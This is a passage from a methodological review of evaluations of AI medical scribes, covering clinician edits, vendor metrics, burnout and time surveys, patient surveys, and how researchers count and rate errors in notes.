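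Clinicians make some edits for readers outside the clinic. A neurosurgeon said that an insurer might not approve an operation unless the note recorded a certain number of weeks of physical therapy. Others wanted a note that another doctor could scan quickly. If a clinician asks about black stool, the draft may repeat those words, but one interviewee wanted the medical term, as in "patient denies melena". The clinicians in *Listening to the note* also described reworking drafts to suit local conventions and particular readers.

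When a clinician adds a hedge to a draft, it is hard to tell from the text alone whether the scribe made an error. In the interviews, one clinician said the scribe had turned a spoken "possibly" into a definite statement, so adding the hedge back would correct an error. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. The draft might have recorded that doctor's words correctly. Software that compares the draft with the final note would classify both edits the same way.

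The clinicians were mostly frequent users of the scribe, two had co-authored the study, and they were commenting on selected examples. A clinician's general account of why people add hedges is weaker evidence than the reason a clinician gives for a particular hedge in a note signed that morning.

### Had the scribe heard it?

A transcript can show whether the scribe had the information that a clinician added, which the draft and signed note alone cannot. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, kept all three for 248 patients at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne. Twenty doctors had chosen to use the scribe over four weeks. Markers at the start and end of the scribe's text let the researchers find it in the hospital record.

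The doctors made 872 additions and 271 deletions. For 722 of the additions (83%), the researchers found the same information in the transcript, so the scribe had apparently received it but either left it out of the draft or put it in a form the doctor did not want. A better draft could probably have avoided most of the additions, though not every addition necessarily corrected an error, since a summary has to leave things out.

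The high share may be partly due to dictation. The transcript could contain the conversation, the doctor's dictation, or both, and a doctor who dictates the examination gives the scribe facts that would go unsaid in an ordinary conversation. The researchers also used a language model to match additions to the transcript and did not report checking the model's accuracy.

Abridge's own data suggest that clinicians also often add information the model did not have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), all affiliated with the company, examined edits to the assessment and plan in 30,000 encounters. They estimate that 45.6% of the notes had at least one edit that was not supported by the model's input. For example, a doctor might have added a blood result that arrived after the visit, which the model could not have included however well it wrote.

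The estimate is rough. An AI tagger flagged 57% of the notes, one author reviewed 20 and judged 80% to be true cases, and the team multiplied the two percentages. With only 20 notes reviewed, the share of true cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between 32% and 54%, before allowing for any cases the tagger missed. The estimate doesn't conflict with the Melbourne result, because Jeong and colleagues counted notes while Akhlaghi and colleagues counted additions. Melbourne's 150 unsupported additions could have been spread over as many as 60% of its notes.

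Akhlaghi and colleagues also used the edits to estimate how much time the scribe saved. They calculated a saving of 7.1 hours over the 248 notes, using assumed speeds of 52 words a minute for typing and 238 for reading rather than timing the doctors. The calculation also assumes that each doctor read the whole draft once and would have typed a note just as long without the scribe. The paper's word counts are inconsistent, since the draft words plus the additions and minus the deletions come to 60,455, but the paper gives 54,140 words in the signed notes. Four of the authors hold posts with NexusMD.ai, which supplied the scribe, although the paper says the company had no influence on the study.

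### When the signed note becomes the answer key

At Included Health, Morse and colleagues compared drafts of the history section with the versions that clinicians submitted. They define an edit rate in their methods, but their main results are length and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context. The drafts averaged 1,215 characters and the submitted versions 1,169, about 4% fewer. The BERTScore was 0.97 out of 1. The researchers infer that clinicians mainly made the notes more concise and kept the meaning.

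That may be right, but average length is a poor measure of what clinicians changed. A doctor who deletes 200 characters of repetition and adds 150 about a missed symptom shortens the note by only 50 characters but changes its content a good deal. A draft and its signed note can also score as highly similar even if the doctor added or removed a "no" that reverses a finding. Morse and colleagues treat the signed note as correct because the company requires clinicians to review every draft thoroughly, but a lack of edits doesn't show whether they did.

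The assumption matters when a company trains software on the edits. Morse and colleagues used about 130,000 pairs to train a smaller model to revise drafts as clinicians would. The model shortened the history section by 17%, but it also removed some pertinent negatives, which are relevant symptoms that the patient does not have. Clinicians in the Irvine interviews said they often had to add pertinent negatives themselves. Jeong and colleagues found a related problem with simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. Models trained on all the edits wrote more unsupported statements, because the answers they were trained to produce included facts missing from the input. Filtering out the unsupported edits, along with those that reflected personal preference, largely avoided this and kept much of the improvement.

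### Effort reduction as a benchmark

Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose judging scribes in live use by how much of each draft the clinician keeps. They call the measure effort reduction:

effort reduction = amount of draft content retained in the signed note ÷ total amount of draft content

For notes, effort reduction is the share of the draft's tokens (words or pieces of words) that the clinician kept, as measured by the longest common subsequence. Unlike ROUGE-L recall, this measure divides by the length of the draft. In the chest pain example, the first doctor kept seven of the draft's ten words, so effort reduction would be about 70%.

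Kang and Zhang work for Knowtex and measured the company's own scribe. They report an effort reduction of 97.99% across more than a million signed encounters in 13 specialties, or at least 95.7% if formatting edits are counted.

The effort reduction score does not fall when clinicians add text. If a scribe wrote one correct sentence and the doctor kept it and typed another twenty, the score would be 100%. Kang and Zhang's protocol therefore also requires a figure for the share of the signed note that the scribe wrote. They withhold that figure, along with the share of drafts that clinicians signed and the spread of scores between encounters. They acknowledge that without these figures, readers cannot tell whether clinicians kept substantive content or standard template text they never meant to edit. Knowtex's scribe also draws on the previous visit's note, so some of the retained text may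 have been carried forward from that note.

The formula measures less than its name suggests, because checking a draft takes effort even when the doctor changes nothing. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Kang and Zhang propose measuring active review time as well, partly to detect doctors who keep nearly everything after almost no review, but they publish no times. They also state that accepted text is not necessarily correct and that the company audits a sample of signed notes for factual consistency, but the audit results are not public.

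A common protocol would still be useful, because if vendors reported every item in it, buyers could at least see whether a high score came from complete drafts or short ones. The published 97.99% figure comes from a company's incomplete report on its own product.

### What an untouched draft can mean

At UC Davis, Taylor and colleagues obtained data on edits to 960 notes from a two-month pilot. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. They all used the same scribe, so much of that range probably comes from differences in their patients, specialties and habits.

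Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of words, compared with 8% for family doctors. When physicians rated a sample of drafts for safety problems, all 26 of the specialists' ratings were perfect, while family doctors gave some drafts much lower ratings. The samples are small and mostly cover different notes, and the physicians were rating drafts of their own visits. Even so, the contrast fits the idea that specialists were rewriting acceptable drafts to suit their own preferences.

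Light editing is no easier to interpret. In Cho and colleagues' study, 4 of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify showed no change in the counted terms in any section. They may have had excellent drafts, no time to read them, or too much faith in the software. They may also have corrected numbers and doses, which the dictionary would not pick up. Omissions are a particular problem because a note does not show what is missing from it, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety*. If a patient mentions breathlessness and the draft leaves it out, the doctor has to remember the remark to notice the gap.

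A doctor may sign a draft unchanged because it is accurate or because they missed an error. Comparing the draft with the recording can distinguish the two, at least for anything said aloud. If a doctor signs "No history of diabetes" unchanged but the patient says on the recording that she takes insulin for diabetes, the doctor missed an error.

For heavily edited notes, researchers could ask clinicians to read the draft and the signed version, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. Both versions would need the same layout, since formatting such as bullet points might reveal which is the draft. If reviewers had the recording and still showed no preference across many pairs, most of the edits were probably stylistic. The ear, nose and throat notes at Davis would be good for trying this.

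Neither method can show whether a doctor signed a faulty draft because they were hurried or because they trusted it. Researchers would have to ask the doctor about that particular note, preferably the same day, and compare the answer with how long the draft was open. Few doctors will volunteer that they did not read something they signed. But the distinction matters for fixing the problem, because a warning about fabrications might help a doctor who trusts the scribe too much but would do little for one who is hurried.

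## What do surveys of clinicians and patients measure?

Some researchers ask clinicians to fill in a short form after each consultation, because clinicians can answer questions about a particular note only while they remember the visit. Others ask about several weeks of work at a time, in a questionnaire sent once or twice during a study.

### A form after each visit, or a questionnaire every few months

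Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, tested a scribe called Relisten in Catalan primary care centres. After a consultation, clinicians rated the scribe's work from 1 to 10 on the platform where they had reviewed the draft. The transcription averaged 8.0. Because each rating belongs to one visit, researchers can look up the draft behind a low score.

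Forms like this soon become tedious to fill in. Clinicians returned 213 of them but skipped some of the questions. Only 128 forms included a rating for the audio, and 157 included one for the patient's history. The researchers also recruited fewer patients towards the end, when clinics were busier. They report a 48% response rate across 444 visits, but that total appears to include control visits, which had no draft to rate. If about half the visits used the scribe, clinicians returned a form for nearly all of those.

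In the Hawaii pilot, Harvey and colleagues collected ratings of 494 notes, about 2% of the more than 25,600 that the scribe produced. Clinicians gave 87% of the rated notes a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy. Harvey and colleagues do not explain how clinicians came to rate those notes. Clinicians might have chosen notes that were unusually good or bad, or notes from less busy times, so the rated notes may not be typical.

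A periodic questionnaire takes less effort and suits outcomes that no single visit can show, such as burnout. But clinicians have to sum up weeks of work from memory, and one bad day last week may affect their answers more than a dozen ordinary days before it. Some questionnaires used this way were designed for something else. The NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the US space agency, measures workload during a task or directly afterwards, according to *Workload and influencing factors in non-emergency medical transfers*. Studies of scribes often use its questions to ask about note-writing in general.

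### Four standard questionnaires

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Scoring | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Z | Burnout, stress, satisfaction and seven working conditions | 10 items; the burnout item has five answers, and 3 or above counts as burnout | "I am definitely burning out and have one or more symptoms of burnout" |
| Professional Fulfillment Index | Burnout and fulfilment over the past two weeks | 16 items scored 0 to 4; an average of 1.33 or more on the burnout items counts as burnout | "Less interested in talking with my patients" |
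| Physician task load | Mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort | Four items from the NASA index | "How mentally demanding is it to write your notes" |
| System Usability Scale | How easy a piece of software is to use | 10 items, converted to a score from 0 to 100 | "I thought the system was easy to use" |

*Trends in Clinician Burnout With Associated Mitigating and Aggravating Factors* reports that researchers have validated the Mini-Z burnout item against the emotional exhaustion section of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, the usual standard for measuring burnout. Studies of scribes often use this item without the other nine Mini-Z items.

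The item is quick to answer but measures change poorly. A clinician who moves from answer 3 to 2 no longer counts as burned out, while one who improves from 5 to 3 still does. The wording of answer 3 also varies. *Trends in Insomnia, Burnout, and Functional Impairment among Health Care Providers* words it as "definitely burning out", but some scribe researchers use "beginning to burn out". A tired doctor might choose the milder wording more readily.

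Trockel, Bohman and colleagues (2017), in *A Brief Instrument to Assess Both Burnout and Professional Fulfillment in Physicians*, designed the Professional Fulfillment Index to detect changes over weeks. The Maslach inventory is less suitable for that because people report how often they have had a feeling over as long as a year. Trockel and colleagues gave several questionnaires to the same 250 physicians. The single burnout item classified 32% of them as burned out, the Professional Fulfillment Index 39%, and the full Maslach inventory 49%. Readers therefore need to know which questionnaire produced a burnout rate, because a hospital that reports 35% may be no better off than one that reports 50% if the two used different questionnaires.

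System Usability Scale scores are easy to misread because they look like percentages. *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load* explains that each answer earns 0 to 4 points, with scoring reversed for even-numbered items, and that the total is multiplied by 2.5. Someone who chooses the neutral answer every time scores 50. Researchers also need to make clear which software they mean, since a doctor may like the scribe but dislike the EHR.

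Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, found that only a small subset of scribe studies used a validated measure of workload. Most relied on documentation time, a single satisfaction rating or a burnout scale. Researchers have good reason to write some of their own questions, because no standard questionnaire covers, for example, whether a draft sounds like the doctor who signs it. But nobody knows how much the answers to such questions vary when nothing has changed, so a small improvement is hard to interpret.

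Changing a validated questionnaire causes a similar problem, as the best-known survey of scribe users shows.

### Burnout after 30 days

In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) studied clinicians in six US health systems before they started using Abridge's scribe and again after 30 days. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, a drop of 13.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 19.7).

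The study enrolled 451 clinicians, of whom 272 (60%) completed both surveys, and the analysis included 263. One site with 69 respondents had left out the burnout question, so the burnout figures come from 184 people. The fall in burnout among them was a net change of about 24 clinicians. Olson and colleagues could not compare clinicians who completed both surveys with those who did not. If burnout had stayed the same among the 40% who did not, the fall across everyone enrolled would have been nearer 8 percentage points.

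The paper also reports 74% lower odds of burnout. This figure is a model's estimate of the change in odds for an individual clinician. The number of burned-out clinicians fell by a quarter, not by three-quarters as readers might assume from the 74%.

Olson and colleagues also converted the burnout answers to a 10-point scale, on which the average fell from 4.59 to 4.12, or about a fifth of a step on the original five-answer question. In Harvey and colleagues' study in Hawaii, the average fell by about the same amount, from 2.8 to 2.6 out of 5, and the share with burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%. Harvey and colleagues concluded that burnout had not changed significantly, but their study had only 79 clinicians, so the two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest.

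Neither study had a control group, and some clinicians may have signed up during an unusually bad period that would have passed without the scribe. Olson and colleagues' survey method could also have biased the results in the scribe's favor. Abridge sent the survey at five of the six health systems, answers were not anonymous, and local teams reminded people to reply. Clinicians who wanted to keep the scribe had a reason to report that it was helping. Two investigators with no role in the rollout and no payment from Abridge did the statistical analysis, which protects against bias in the calculations but can't correct for biased answers.

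Another problem with the workload results is that the questions changed between surveys. Olson and colleagues used three questions from the NASA index, and the average score fell from 7.1 to 4.5 out of 10. In the follow-up survey, these questions began with "With Abridge", so they covered only note-writing with the scribe, whereas the first survey had covered all of a clinician's note-writing. A doctor who used the scribe for half of their visits could report a large improvement even if the other half were as tiring as before. The added words also reminded respondents which product they were judging.

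Gong and colleagues combined three before-and-after studies of scribes and estimated that the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). They rated the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because the participants were volunteers and early adopters. They estimated that the effect in a new setting could range from a very large fall in the odds of burnout to a large rise.

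### What Capio's clinicians remembered

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) studied a scribe made by Tandem Health and used at Capio, a healthcare provider in Sweden. The study analysed editing data from notes by 1,295 clinicians, but its main outcome came from a survey that 177 clinicians answered. These clinicians estimated that a typical note took 6.69 minutes without the scribe and 4.72 minutes with it, a reduction of 29%.

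Clinicians at Capio estimated how long notes took with and without the scribe in the same survey, after using it for at least three months. They had to remember how long notes used to take, and they could see that the researchers wanted a comparison. A clinician who liked the scribe would find it hard to report that notes took longer with it. Olson and colleagues instead asked clinicians about working without a scribe while they were still doing so.

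Sanmark and colleagues relied on clinicians' recall because they had no other way to compare times before and after the scribe was introduced. The scribe's software recorded how long clinicians spent editing each draft, but it had no earlier data, and the researchers could not get the EHR logs. The median editing time was 93 seconds, far below the 4.72 minutes that clinicians remembered. The two measures cover different work, because clinicians might have included writing prescriptions in the time they remembered, and they did some editing in the EHR after the note had left the scribe. The editing data also exclude 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, which clinicians might have accepted unchanged, edited elsewhere or thrown away.

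The survey went only to clinicians who had used the scribe for at least three months, created more than 100 notes with it, produced at least one document or certificate, and tried a feature for editing by instruction. Of the 517 who qualified, Capio invited 451, and 39% of those replied. Respondents made up about one in seven of the clinicians in the editing data. Nine in ten respondents wanted to keep using the scribe, which is unsurprising because the survey selected clinicians who had already kept using it.

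Respondents also rated their stress from administrative tasks and how present they felt with patients, with and without the scribe. The average ratings improved by 0.7 and 0.6 points out of 5, but the median change was zero for both. So at least half of the respondents reported no improvement on each question, even in this favourable group.

The large number of notes makes the editing time precise, but it does nothing for the 29%, which depends on 177 memories.

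### Perceived and logged savings in San Francisco

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) compares physicians' impressions with their EHR logs at the University of California, San Francisco. The study included 310 physicians who had chosen to use a scribe. About 90 days after starting, 252 of them answered a question about how the scribe affected their documentation time. Of these, 32.5% said it significantly decreased that time, 54.0% said it somewhat decreased it, and ten physicians said documentation took longer.

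Logged documentation time also fell, from an average of 22.2 minutes per scheduled clinic hour to 17.3. But the physicians who thought they had saved the most time were not reliably the ones whose logged time had fallen the most. Adler-Milstein and colleagues estimated that a physician with no change in logged time had a 31.1% chance of reporting a significant decrease, compared with 42.5% for a physician who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

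Few physicians could have saved 20 minutes per hour, because the average before the scribe was only 22. Under the same model, a physician who saved five minutes, which is close to the average saving, has about a 34% chance of reporting that they save time, hardly different from a physician who saved nothing. Asking physicians whether they save time is therefore a poor way to identify those who do.

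The two measures could still be related. The association was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.975 per minute, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.01), but for a 20-minute saving, the interval ranges from slightly lower odds of reporting a larger benefit to odds more than three times as high. The survey had few answer options, and most people chose one of two. The logs can also miss time spent reading a draft. Errors in either measure would make a real relationship look weaker.

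The Hawaii pilot had a similar mismatch between survey and logs. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week in the EHR outside clinic hours, and afterwards six did. In the logs, pajama time among frequent users fell by only 3.6 minutes per scheduled day, a change that was not statistically significant. Part of the gap arises because the survey included all 79 clinicians, not only frequent users, and because their answers could include notes written at lunchtime on a clinic day, which pajama time excludes. But lunchtime work is unlikely to explain the whole difference between a few minutes a day and several hours a week.

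### Biased memory, or real relief?

One explanation for these gaps is that clinicians misremember. Sanmark and colleagues cite research in which health professionals overestimated their documentation time by up to a factor of two, although their estimates correlated moderately with actual times. If Capio's clinicians had doubled both of their figures, the true saving would be about one minute per note instead of two, but the 29% would still be right. If they exaggerated only how long notes used to take, the percentage would also be wrong.

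General enthusiasm for the scribe may also affect the answers. Capio clinicians who found the scribe easy to use reported saving about four minutes more per note than those who did not, and greater improvements in stress and attention to patients. Measured editing time did not significantly predict how much time clinicians thought they had saved. One would expect this pattern if people who like a product praise everything about it. But only about 15 respondents found the scribe hard to use, and a scribe that is hard to use may actually save less time.

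The other explanation is that doctors asked about time may partly be answering about effort, which a scribe can ease in ways that logged time doesn't capture. Without a scribe, a doctor may have to remember the details of six consultations until lunch. With one, the drafts are already written, and five minutes of correcting them may feel much shorter than five minutes of writing from memory. In Hawaii, logged time in notes fell by 21% among frequent users, while clinicians' ratings of how rushed they felt fell by 58% and of mental demand by 46%.

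Olson and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Clinicians reported that writing notes was much less demanding and that they gave patients more attention, but their estimate of how many extra patients they could fit into a clinic session stayed at about 2.2. Clinicians who only wanted to praise the scribe would probably have raised that estimate too. This evidence is limited because only 91 people answered that question both times.

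Both explanations are probably partly true, and they matter for different decisions. A hospital that wants to add appointments should rely on logs or observation, because it needs to know how many minutes doctors actually save. If the goal is to keep its doctors, how tiring they find their work matters even when the minutes barely change, so questions about effort are more useful than questions about time. However, note-writing also feels easier to doctors who have stopped checking the drafts.

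Researchers could test for general enthusiasm by asking about work the scribe does not affect, such as dealing with patients' messages. If clinicians said that work had also become much easier, some of the improvement in their other answers would probably come from enthusiasm.

### Asking patients in Singapore and Catalonia

In Singapore, Tan and colleagues also surveyed patients straight after consultations that used the scribe. The patients came from one clinic session with each of four clinicians, and 39 of the 45 eligible patients took part. Twenty-seven (69%) agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, and 20 (51%) gave a neutral answer when asked whether the scribe had enhanced their visit. None said they were uncomfortable with it, but with only 39 respondents, the true share of uncomfortable patients could be as high as about 7%.

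The survey included only patients whose visits used a scribe. Patients who said the doctor had focused on them more were therefore comparing the visit with what they remembered or expected, and those seeing the doctor for the first time had no earlier visit to compare. Tan and colleagues argue that the observers' timings support the patients' answers. Eighteen of the surveyed patients had also been observed, and 11 of them felt that the doctor had focused on them more. In the observed sessions with the same clinicians, eye contact took up 73% of the consultation with the scribe and 63% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing the eye contact those 11 patients received with that of the other seven would be a better check.

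The Catalan study did have a comparison group. Patients alternated between consultations with the scribe and ordinary ones, then rated ten aspects of the visit from 1 to 5. Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues received 161 forms from the scribe group and 128 from the control group. Average scores ranged from 4.35 to 4.70, and none of the ten averages differed significantly between the groups.

Control patients gave an average score of 4.58 out of 5 for how well the professional listened, which left little room for improvement (a ceiling effect). Even if every patient in the scribe group had given a perfect score, the average would have been only 0.42 higher. The actual difference was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.18, so a large gain on this scale is unlikely. However, the scale can't record an improvement for patients who would already give an ordinary visit a 5.

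The largest difference, 0.16 points in favour of the scribe group, was in ratings of how well the professional had explained the research. The professional gave that explanation before patients were assigned to a group, so the scribe should not have affected it. This item unintentionally serves the same purpose as the test question about unrelated work, and it suggests that chance or general goodwill can produce differences as large as any of the others in the study.

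Harvey and colleagues had thousands of patient surveys, but the scores were again too high to rise much. Among clinicians who used the scribe often, the share of patients who said the provider had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2%, which was not a significant change. Clinicians noticed more of a difference, and their average rating of their own ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Doctors may have already seemed attentive to patients while typing, and only the doctors may have noticed that it now took less effort.

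### Missing patients and polite ones

The patients most likely to have trouble with a scribe are often missing from these surveys. The study in Catalonia excluded patients who were under 18, did not speak Catalan or Spanish fluently, or refused to be recorded. Refusal removed people from both groups because the researchers recorded the control visits too. In Singapore, surveyors spoke to some patients in Mandarin, Chinese dialects or Malay, but doctors could exclude patients they considered unsuitable, such as someone who had just received a poor prognosis. This would spare distressed patients a questionnaire, but it would also leave out visits in which a recording device might have felt especially intrusive.

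Other patients do not answer. About a third of the Catalan visits produced no patient form, and because the forms were anonymous, the researchers could not check how those patients differed. In *Assessing Patient-Reported Satisfaction With Care and Documentation Time in Primary Care*, Vidal-Alaball, Alonso and colleagues (2025) planned for the clinician to hand over the paper form at the end of the visit. A clinician who forgot, or who decided against it after a tense conversation, may have left an unhappy patient out of the survey.

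Patients who do answer may be generous because they like their doctor, depend on that doctor for future care, or worry that a complaint will get back to them. Vidal-Alaball and colleagues planned for patients to put anonymous forms in a box outside the consulting room, which should have made criticism easier. In Singapore, the surveyors did not work with the clinicians, but patients had to answer aloud, inside the clinic. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been reluctant to criticise the technology.

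Politeness distorts results less when a study has a control group, because it raises both groups' scores. But it also hides differences between the groups by pushing scores towards the top of the scale. Without a control group, politeness inflates the result, so it may account for some of Singapore's 69%.

The Catalan researchers also planned not to tell patients beforehand whether their visit would use the scribe, so that expectations would not affect their answers. This probably worked only partly, since patients can see whether the doctor is typing.

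More specific questions would reduce the effect of politeness on patients' answers. A patient who would never call a doctor inattentive might still report having to repeat something, or not mentioning a problem because of the recording. Surveys could also ask patients whether the note matches what they told the doctor, which none of these three did.

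## How do researchers count errors in the notes?

Before anyone can count errors in a note, they have to decide what an error is. A patient may object that her note leaves out her dizziness, while her doctor may have left it out on purpose. Researchers use different categories, but most of them come down to three types. These examples are from Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial scribes:

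- An omission leaves out something relevant. A doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the draft included the advice that followed but no diagnosis.
- A fabrication is something the consultation does not support. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy.
- A misstatement gets wrong something that the doctor or patient did say. A doctor advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the draft gave the dose as 500 mg, half the right amount.

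A count of errors does not measure how much harm each one could do. The false aspirin allergy could lead a hospital to withhold a standard treatment from someone having a heart attack. The scribes also repeatedly replaced words like "yesterday" with calendar dates, which would seldom affect care.

It also matters whether researchers check the scribe's drafts or the notes clinicians sign. Errors in drafts show how well the scribe performs, while errors in signed notes show how well the scribe and the clinician perform together. Most available counts are of drafts.

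### Physicians rate their own drafts

At UC Davis, Taylor and colleagues asked the 31 physicians in their pilot to assess ten of their own drafts on each of two days. The physicians assessed 356 of the 7,545 drafts that the scribe produced. They usually did this on the day of the visit, and the form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

The form covered omissions, fabrications, bias and "accidental inclusions". An accidental inclusion was something mentioned in the visit that the scribe misattributed or should have left out. One draft, for example, listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Physicians rated the risk of harm from each error, assuming nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

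| Type of error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 | Share rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 | 11% |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | 22% |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | 15% |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 50% |

Omissions were the most common errors, but physicians rated fabrications as serious twice as often as omissions. That difference could be due to chance because there were few serious errors. The share of drafts counted as faulty depends on how severe an error must be to count. In this case, 32% of drafts had at least one error that physicians rated 1 or higher, and 5.3% had a serious error, rated 4 or 5.

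The severity ratings depended on each physician's judgement. Physicians gave a 3 to a draft that wrongly said a patient was taking methadone, a 4 to one that wrongly said a patient had diabetes, and a 5 to one that left out a CT scan. Only one physician rated each draft, so the study cannot show whether another would have agreed. Omissions also depended on the physician's judgement, since the study counted anything the physician would have included when writing the note alone.

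A more basic problem is that the physicians looking for errors were also the ones who would sign the notes. They would presumably correct any error they reported. The count leaves out the errors they overlooked, which are the most likely to end up in the record. The 5.3% is therefore a poor guide to how many signed notes contain a serious error.

Surveys of users have the same weakness. In Blease and colleagues' UK survey, 44% of scribe users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, and 52% considered the errors minor or insignificant. Harvey and colleagues also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes. An independent auditor can compare a note with a recording without knowing the algorithm, though Harvey and colleagues argue that independent checks are difficult because vendors keep their algorithms secret.

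### Comments from 55 physicians

Taylor and colleagues had to remind physicians repeatedly to submit their ratings. Researchers can also analyse the complaints that physicians send in unprompted. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, had typed into the scribe's app about particular drafts. The data covered 50,123 visits and 470 physicians, but only 467 visits had a comment, and those comments came from 55 physicians.

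The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings, then removed 77 unrelated to safety. Of the remaining 390, 72 (18.5%) concerned medication. Physicians complained of wrong doses, misspelled drug names and vague instructions for tapering off a drug.

The 18.5% is a share of comments, so it does not show how many notes had a medication error. It also depends on which physicians chose to comment. One physician sent 151 comments, while 415 sent none. A group of comments about sleep medicine, 17.2% of the safety comments, seems to reflect one sleep specialist who complained often. Dai and colleagues warn that a lack of comments does not mean the notes were safe, since a physician may correct an error without reporting it. If physicians would have found fault with just one draft in ten, the comments would cover fewer than a tenth of those drafts.

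The comments are still useful for finding problems that researchers had not thought to look for. Some described scribes confusing a patient's history with a caregiver's. A hospital could audit visits that a caregiver attended to find out how often this happens.

### Reviewers who were not in the room

Independent reviewers have less reason to favour a note than the clinician who signed it, but they need to know what happened in the consultation. In *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality*, students listened to a whole recording before they scored notes on it. They did not know whether each note was written by a person, written by the scribe, or drafted by the scribe and edited by a person. The recording lets reviewers spot omissions, but listening to it takes at least as long as the consultation.

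*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* adds a comparison with notes by physicians. Physicians wrote notes from recordings of 97 real visits, and two specialists scored each of these notes and each note by an AI scribe from the company Suki. Fox and colleagues report that the reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians', and point out that a standard that faults a fifth of physicians' notes may be unusually strict. Without the comparison, the 31% would look much worse. However, all the researchers had ties to Suki.

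Reviewers can judge less about a note when they have no recording of the consultation. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, Olsen, Harbig and colleagues (2026) examined signed notes, which few studies do. Two physicians rated 475 notes by 20 GPs without knowing which came from before the GPs had a scribe and which came from afterwards. About half came from each period. The average quality score rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 5.

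That increase came entirely from one reviewer, whose average rose from 4.00 to 4.63, while the other's fell from 4.58 to 4.44. The reviewers agreed little on quality, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. One was a GP and the other a hospital rheumatologist, and Olsen and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted different things from a note. Neither reviewer could tell whether a sentence was true, even if it was clear and well organised.

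### What a quality score adds together

Many reviewers use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, a questionnaire for judging clinical notes. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* lists its nine items: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and consistent. Reviewers score each from 1 to 5, so totals range from 9 to 45.

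A total like this can hide a dangerous error. A note that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else gets 41 out of 45. Memon and colleagues used eight of the items to compare 18 pairs of notes from the Gold Coast. Each pair had one note by a clinician and one by the scribe for the same appointment. The scribe's notes scored higher overall, 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, mainly because they were better organised and more thorough. They averaged slightly lower for accuracy, 4.67 against 4.83. That gap is only three points across all 18 pairs, so it could easily be chance, but it shows how a scribe could improve the total while making notes less accurate.

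Researchers also change the questionnaire to suit their studies. The students who listened to recordings used seven of its items. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, researchers dropped "up to date" and reworded "synthesised" to ask whether the note reflected the clinician's own understanding of the patient. Scores from different versions are not comparable, even as percentages.

Reviewers often disagree when they use the PDQI-9. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 220 emergency department notes in which the correlation between two ratings of the same note was 0.07, close to zero. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, pairs of raters gave identical scores 62% of the time, but their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.19.

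Researchers at the University of Wisconsin and Epic adapted the PDQI-9 for text written by language models. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes the new version, the PDSQI-9. The researchers removed the items "up to date" and "consistent", added items on citations and stigmatising language, and wrote scoring rules that emphasise fabrications and omissions. Seven physicians used it to score summaries of patients' earlier records. Agreement between them, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.867 overall, which the paper calls strong.

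That figure is for the average of several physicians' scores, which is steadier than any one physician's. If five physicians scored each summary, the standard formula gives about 0.57 for a single physician. On another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, agreement was 0.77 on whether a summary cited its sources, but 0.39 on accuracy and 0.42 on thoroughness, the two items closest to an error count. The team had also told the language models to put mistakes in many of the summaries. Reviewers agree more easily when some texts are deliberately bad, so they might agree less on a hospital's ordinary notes.

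### A language model scores 7,966 notes

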